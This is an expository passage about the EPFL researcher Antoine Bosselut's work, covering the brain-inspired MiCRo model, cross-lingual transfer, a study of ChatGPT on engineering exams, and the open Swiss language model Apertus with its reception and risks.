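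A language model processes text through a stack of layers. In MiCRo, each layer contains four modules, or "experts", for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. At every layer, a component called a router picks an expert for each word, so "cat" in "The cat is asleep" may go to one expert in the first layer and another in the second. Many large models already route words among experts, but their developers usually let training determine how the experts specialize. The MiCRo team chose the four roles in advance, based on well-studied brain regions, and trained a module for each.

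EPFL illustrates the routing with a prompt about Emma, who wants to split a 60-franc dinner bill among three friends but knows that one of them, Jake, has lost his job and is too proud to mention it. The numbers go to the logic expert, which can calculate that each share is 20 francs, and the words about Jake's situation go to the social expert, which can infer that Emma might quietly cover his share.

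The team also borrowed a test from neuroscience, in which researchers compare people's brain activity during difficult and easy mathematics to find the regions involved in hard thinking. AlKhamissi's group gave MiCRo demanding mathematical problems and checked which experts were most active. AlKhamissi said that the model "was able to identify those experts on its own". Since the team had trained each module for its role, the result is best read as a check that the training worked.

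Users can also steer MiCRo by strengthening or suppressing an expert. For example, they can strengthen the social expert to get a more socially attentive answer. With an ordinary model, they would have to ask for one in the prompt, which might not work.

ICTjournal's *L'EPFL s'inspire du cerveau humain pour concevoir un LLM* (2026), a Swiss trade-press report, reports EPFL's claim that this design makes the model's workings easier to read. This is true in a limited sense, because a record of the routing shows which module handled each word, and an ordinary model has no record as simple. But each module is itself a neural network with many parameters, and knowing that a number went to the logic expert does not reveal what the expert did with it. If MiCRo divided the bill wrongly, the routing record might look the same as for a correct answer.

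The labels are also reliable only to the extent that the experts specialize. If the social expert does some of the arithmetic, its name is misleading. Researchers can test this by switching off one expert at a time and checking what the model can no longer do. Removing the logic expert should ruin the model's mathematics and leave its social reasoning mostly intact. Bayazit and colleagues asked the same question about GPT-2, but it should be much easier to answer in MiCRo because the candidate parts are already marked out. Steering also depends on this separation, since turning down an expert that does several jobs would have side effects.

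### Separating language from local knowledge

The project funded by the ERC grant, RESPECT-LM, applies a similar idea to languages. Its full title is "Resolving the Paradoxes of Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Language Models", according to ELLIS's *ERC Awards 478 Starting Grants* (2025). In cross-lingual transfer, a model uses in one language what it learned from another. Speakers of most languages depend on it heavily. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and Tanya Petersen points out in *IC Lab wins prestigious ERC Starting Grant* that most have no written content from which to train a model of their own.

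Only some knowledge should transfer between languages. An explanation of how rain forms is as good in Quechua as in English, but the number to call in an emergency, the age at which children start school and what people bring to a funeral depend on where the person asking lives. A model that learned nearly everything from English text may answer such questions in fluent Quechua with facts about the United States. Better transfer could make this worse by carrying over the wrong facts along with the right ones, which may be part of the paradox in the title.

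Bosselut told Petersen that the new algorithms will use what languages have in common to help learn new ones, while "separating out the understanding of local culture and traditions" of each language's speakers. The project also plans modular architectures that keep language apart from knowledge during training. An ordinary model learns both together from the same sentences. The work on GPT-2 suggests that separating out even a dozen facts afterwards takes considerable effort.

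It is unclear how far language can be separated from local culture, because some of what a speaker knows belongs to both. Choosing between *tu* and *vous* in French requires grammar and a sense of how people in a particular place treat strangers, colleagues and in-laws. That knowledge could fit in either a module for French or a module for life in Lausanne.

The project will also develop new benchmarks for local knowledge. Translating an English test costs little, but the translated questions still cover what mattered to the people who wrote the original. A model could do well on them with very little knowledge of the place where the language is spoken.

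The AI2050 fellowship supports a closely related project, whose stated aim is to help models understand and speak languages that are scarce in training data while reflecting the regions and cultures those languages come from. Schmidt Sciences lists the project under "Access", one of the "hard problems" it uses to organize the program.

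## The Apertus language model and his public views on AI, 2021 to 2026

Soon after arriving at EPFL in 2021, Bosselut discussed machines and common sense in an EPFL interview, *Machines don't understand being wet*. He said that a machine might know that water falls from the sky when it rains and that people get wet, without learning that the rain makes them wet. Bosselut had built COMET to supply such connections. He added that models were picking up more of this background as they were trained on more text, because each description of rain adds some detail.

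Bosselut told EPFL that in some cases "the capabilities of these systems have outrun our understanding of them." His example was GPT-3. OpenAI kept its parameters private, so outside researchers could not study how it worked, yet companies were already building products on it. He asked whether anyone should share such products without understanding the model underneath. He also warned that some people have very bad incentives, and hoped that a better understanding of models would lead to "more and better regulation", though he did not name a specific law or rule. He compared the debate to the one over climate change, where people argue against acting because nobody fully understands the problem. He suggested that in ten years this ignorance might look like an excuse for some of the worst harms.

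Earlier that year Bosselut had been one of more than 100 people who wrote *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a paper from a research center at Stanford. A foundation model is a large model that other people adapt to many tasks. The paper warned that every adapted version inherits the defects of the original, and that nobody clearly understood how these models work or when they fail. The second warning closely matches what he told EPFL, but a paper with so many authors is weak evidence of his own views.

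After ChatGPT drew television coverage to AI, Bosselut joined a debate on the Swiss public television program *Infrarouge* on 18 January 2023, with Samia Hurst-Majno of the University of Geneva and Dominique Dirlewanger of the University of Lausanne. EPFL's *Will artificial intelligence replace humans?* (2023) lists the topics, which included education, the creative industries, law and coexistence between people and AI, but none of his arguments. Avis d'expert·e·s, a Swiss archive of broadcasts by academics, also lists him that year in programs on whether AI can understand humor and on the medical model Meditron.

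### ChatGPT and university courses

Bosselut's lab then tested how vulnerable university assessment was to ChatGPT. For *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024), Borges, Foroutan and colleagues collected 5,579 questions from exams, assignments and exercises in 50 EPFL courses. About 70% were in English and the rest in French, and 62% were multiple-choice. The team tested GPT-3.5, which was free, and GPT-4, which required a subscription, on these questions. They used eight prompting methods that any student could copy, from just asking the question to having the model criticize its first answer and try again.

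A student who knows nothing about a subject could submit the most common of the eight answers. GPT-4 scored 65.8% this way and GPT-3.5 scored 52.2%. A student who knows a little might recognize a correct answer without being able to produce it. At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was correct for 85.1% of the questions, so that is the highest score such a student could get by choosing among them.

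When its most common answer was counted, GPT-4 scored at least 50% on the multiple-choice questions in 89% of the courses and on the open questions in 77%. In each of the nine degree or online programs, it reached 50% in at least four fifths of the courses tested. With a pass mark of 70%, it passed between 27% and 57% of the courses. It did well on programming and text and worse on mathematical derivations.

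Earning a degree would require more than this test measured. The team excluded questions with diagrams or other images, and dropped about 57% of the material they first collected. They also left out projects and laboratory work, and many real exams do not allow computers. GPT-4 itself graded the open answers. When teaching staff regraded a sample covering 933 questions, GPT-4's average grade was only 2.75% higher than theirs, but in one course the two differed by 26%. The results are better evidence about unsupervised coursework and online courses, where nothing stops a student from using a chatbot.

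Borges and colleagues asked universities to return to supervised exams for testing memorized facts, and to assume that students will use AI for any work they do at home. They also recommended larger projects and lessons on using AI critically. They called harder questions only a partial solution, because students would do worse on them too. Both models are now long out of date, and the scores show what AI could do in 2023. The advice to rely on projects is also less certain now, because newer models can carry out tasks with many steps.

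### How the team built Apertus

Apertus, whose name is Latin for "open", is a language model that anyone can inspect, unlike GPT-3, which was closed to outside researchers. Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, a research program led by EPFL and ETH Zurich. Bosselut sits on the initiative's steering committee and leads the Apertus project with Martin Jaggi, a professor of machine learning at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. The core team of 17 included two of Bosselut's doctoral students, Angelika Romanou and Mete Ismayilzada. The team trained the model on Alps, a supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), and released it on 2 September 2025.

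Apertus is fully open, and the team published its weights, its training code, intermediate versions from training, and the scripts needed to rebuild the training data. By contrast, many companies publish open-weight models, which people can download and run without knowing what text they were trained on.

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, using up to 4,096 graphics processors. The text came from 1,811 languages, and about 40% of it was not in English. Press accounts differ on these figures. The launch announcement gave "more than 1,000" languages, and one magazine reported 15 billion words, about a thousand times too few.

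The number of languages is a poor guide to how well the model handles each one. The later stage of training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and converse, covered 149 languages, and the team's benchmarks of culture, knowledge and instruction-following covered 94.

The developers used only publicly available text and tried to respect website owners' wishes. Owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied the opt-outs in force in January 2025 to older collections as well. If a newspaper had allowed crawlers in 2019 but blocked them in 2024, the team removed the pages collected in 2019. Opt-outs made after January 2025 were not applied to this version, and a robots.txt file covers only the site it is on, not copies of an article elsewhere.

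They also wanted to stop the model from reciting its training text. Ordinary training rewards a model for predicting every token, so it may learn a passage word for word if the passage appears often. Apertus uses a variant of the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\sum_t g_t}\sum_t g_t\,\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here *g<sub>t</sub>* is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for all others. The model still uses skipped tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of the text diverge from the original. The tokens just before each position determine whether it is skipped, so every copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps moved from copy to copy, the model would eventually learn the whole passage.

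In the team's tests, the objective strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times, without reducing performance on other tasks. The model can still learn the facts in a passage and paraphrase it.

### His case for the model

In *Apertus*, the EPFL AI Center's launch announcement, Bosselut said the model "demonstrates that generative AI can be both powerful and open". He called the release the start of a long-term commitment to AI that serves the public good. Schlag and Jaggi made similar points there about transparency and trust.

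Bosselut explained his reasons more fully that December in an interview with Herzog (2025), published as *Switzerland offers the world a Romansh-speaking AI model*. He spoke of "democratising AI", and Herzog mentions a school in Nigeria that uses Apertus to develop lessons in a language that most models neglect. For languages with little text online, Bosselut relies on cross-lingual transfer. He said the model can learn Romansh from a small amount of text because it has also learned Italian, which is similar. His ERC project, RESPECT-LM, studies the same effect.

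He also argued for specialized models over general ones, telling Herzog that commercial models are not specialized enough for some purposes and that "the more specialised AI is, the stronger it becomes". Some of his earlier results support this. After training on good examples, COMET outperformed the much larger GPT-3 at generating commonsense facts. But specialization builds on what the base model can already do. Herzog suggested that hospitals could use Apertus to develop systems that examine X-rays, but the first version could not process images.

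The same month, he gave a talk in Geneva. In his abstract (University of Geneva, *Apertus*, 2025), he presented the model as a possible basis for "Sovereign AI", meaning AI that follows a country's own priorities. He said Apertus differed from earlier models in its respect for the rights of content owners and its large number of languages.

A few other groups also publish fully open models. Schneier on Security's *Rewiring Democracy Now* compares Apertus with OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, where Bosselut once worked. OLMo's data and code are also open, but the institute is not under public control and depends on Google and NVIDIA for computing power.

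### Criticism and replies

Many early users were disappointed. François Pilet, a Swiss journalist, mocked an answer in which Apertus described Chillon Castle as originally a small fortified village on a rock in the middle of the lake. He put the cost at ten million Swiss francs and called the result a "modern art performance", at a time when the federal institutes were tripling fees for foreign students. According to the launch announcement, the main contribution was over 10 million GPU-hours of computing time on Alps (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). This total also covered research on other models. The ETH Board also contributed money.

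Herzog attributed the mistakes to too little training and data, and reported that Bosselut agreed. Bosselut said the team had done "the lion's share of the work" by building and training a model that others could now use for free.

Other defenders said the critics had misunderstood what Apertus was for. Philippe Cudré-Mauroux, a computer scientist at the University of Fribourg, argued in Swissinfo's *Apertus critics “misunderstand” Swiss AI model* that the institutes had built a general model for companies, researchers and public offices to adapt, not a Swiss ChatGPT, and that people were judging it by chatbots others had made from it. He accepted that it would be less accurate than large companies' models and would sometimes make things up. Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus* also rated the comparison with ChatGPT false.

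This is a fair account of the project's aim, but it does not fully answer the complaint. The team released a version of each model trained to follow users' instructions, so it was reasonable for people to ask it questions. A company that adapts the model also needs it to get basic facts right. Hernández-Cano and colleagues had warned at the launch that Apertus might invent facts or produce toxic text, and that nobody should deploy it without extensive further work and testing.

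Openness did not remove bias either. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces the biases of large commercial models. In SATW's *Ethics cannot be an afterthought*, the AI ethicist Ning Wang said that "stereotyping persists despite transparency". She argued that transparency can expose the assumptions behind a model's filtering and training but cannot settle which ones are right. Researchers can search the training data of Apertus for the source of a bias, which they cannot do with a closed model. Versions that others build on Apertus may inherit its biases, as the Stanford report warned.

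Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that Apertus was the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual benchmarks, and that in some settings it also beat open-weight models. But Swissinfo's *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (September 2026) reported that the original 70-billion-parameter model remained well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino AI company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models when it came out.

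Part of this gap results from the rules the team chose. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, told Swissinfo that a fully open developer has to do without some data, which affects performance. Teo's group chose Apertus anyway because its researchers needed to know exactly what the training data contained.

### Apertus 1.5 and wider use

In June 2026 the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for less powerful computers. Apertus 1.5 followed in July. It can process images and audio as well as text, and according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), it is better at reasoning, following instructions and using software tools. Apertus 2.0 is due in 2027.

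Translation has been one of Apertus's more successful uses. The canton of Ticino runs an adapted version on its own systems to translate sensitive documents, which avoids sending them to a commercial provider. This fits Bosselut's argument for specialized models, since Ticino needs several languages and strict privacy but has little use for advanced mathematics. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation between Switzerland's national languages. In Basel, the news site Bajour uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions.

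Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, was less satisfied. It tested Apertus in a program that answers residents' questions using the city's website, also a fairly narrow task. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that version 1.5 gave more useful answers and was more likely to decline when it lacked information. But it still lagged behind commercial models at keeping to its sources, which Liip considers most important, and the agency had not used it in any client project. Kruckenberg attributed one wrong answer, about Zurich's population, partly to the search software, which had failed to pick the latest source.

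Downloads passed four million by September 2026, and a report at the end of October put them above six million. Oleg Lavrovsky, who runs the project's user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. His figures are a better indication of actual use than download counts, because one person can download a model many times and never use it.

In September 2026 Proton, a Swiss company known for private email, added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant, Lumo. Anchisi (2026) reported in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant* that users can choose to send the researchers anonymized feedback on the answers. Large AI companies improve their models with feedback from millions of people, but the Apertus team had never had feedback from everyday use.

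The partners described their aims differently. Schlag had said in July that Apertus was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Eamonn Maguire, Proton's director of AI, said that Europe's own AI "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it". Lumo's users can choose other models, so the team may soon learn how much quality users will give up for openness.

### National control and misuse

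Bosselut's most recent public statement was in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* in October 2026. He said that without a model like Apertus, "we have no control over the future of AI ...". He said that the companies behind systems such as ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight, or pass all the data they receive to the US government.

Both dangers apply to services that run on a foreign company's computers, but not to a model that a Swiss office downloads and runs itself, even if it is an open-weight model from Meta or Alibaba. Apertus offers a more lasting benefit because those companies could stop publishing their models, while Switzerland now has people who know how to train a new one and a public record of how they trained Apertus.

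Publishing a model's weights also has risks. Ibrahim (2026) reported in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that models like Apertus could help defend against faster and more autonomous cyberattacks, but that criminals could exploit the same abilities. Developers cannot recall weights that people have downloaded, and anyone who has them can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Apertus is weak at programming, which probably makes it less useful to attackers than other free models, but this protection will shrink as the model improves.

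Bosselut spoke about bad incentives and the need for regulation in 2021, four years before Apertus. Searches in French, German and English found no later statement by him on regulation. They also found no statement by him on catastrophic risk, loss of control over AI or the dangers of releasing weights, and no open letter on these subjects signed by him. His views on them are therefore unknown.
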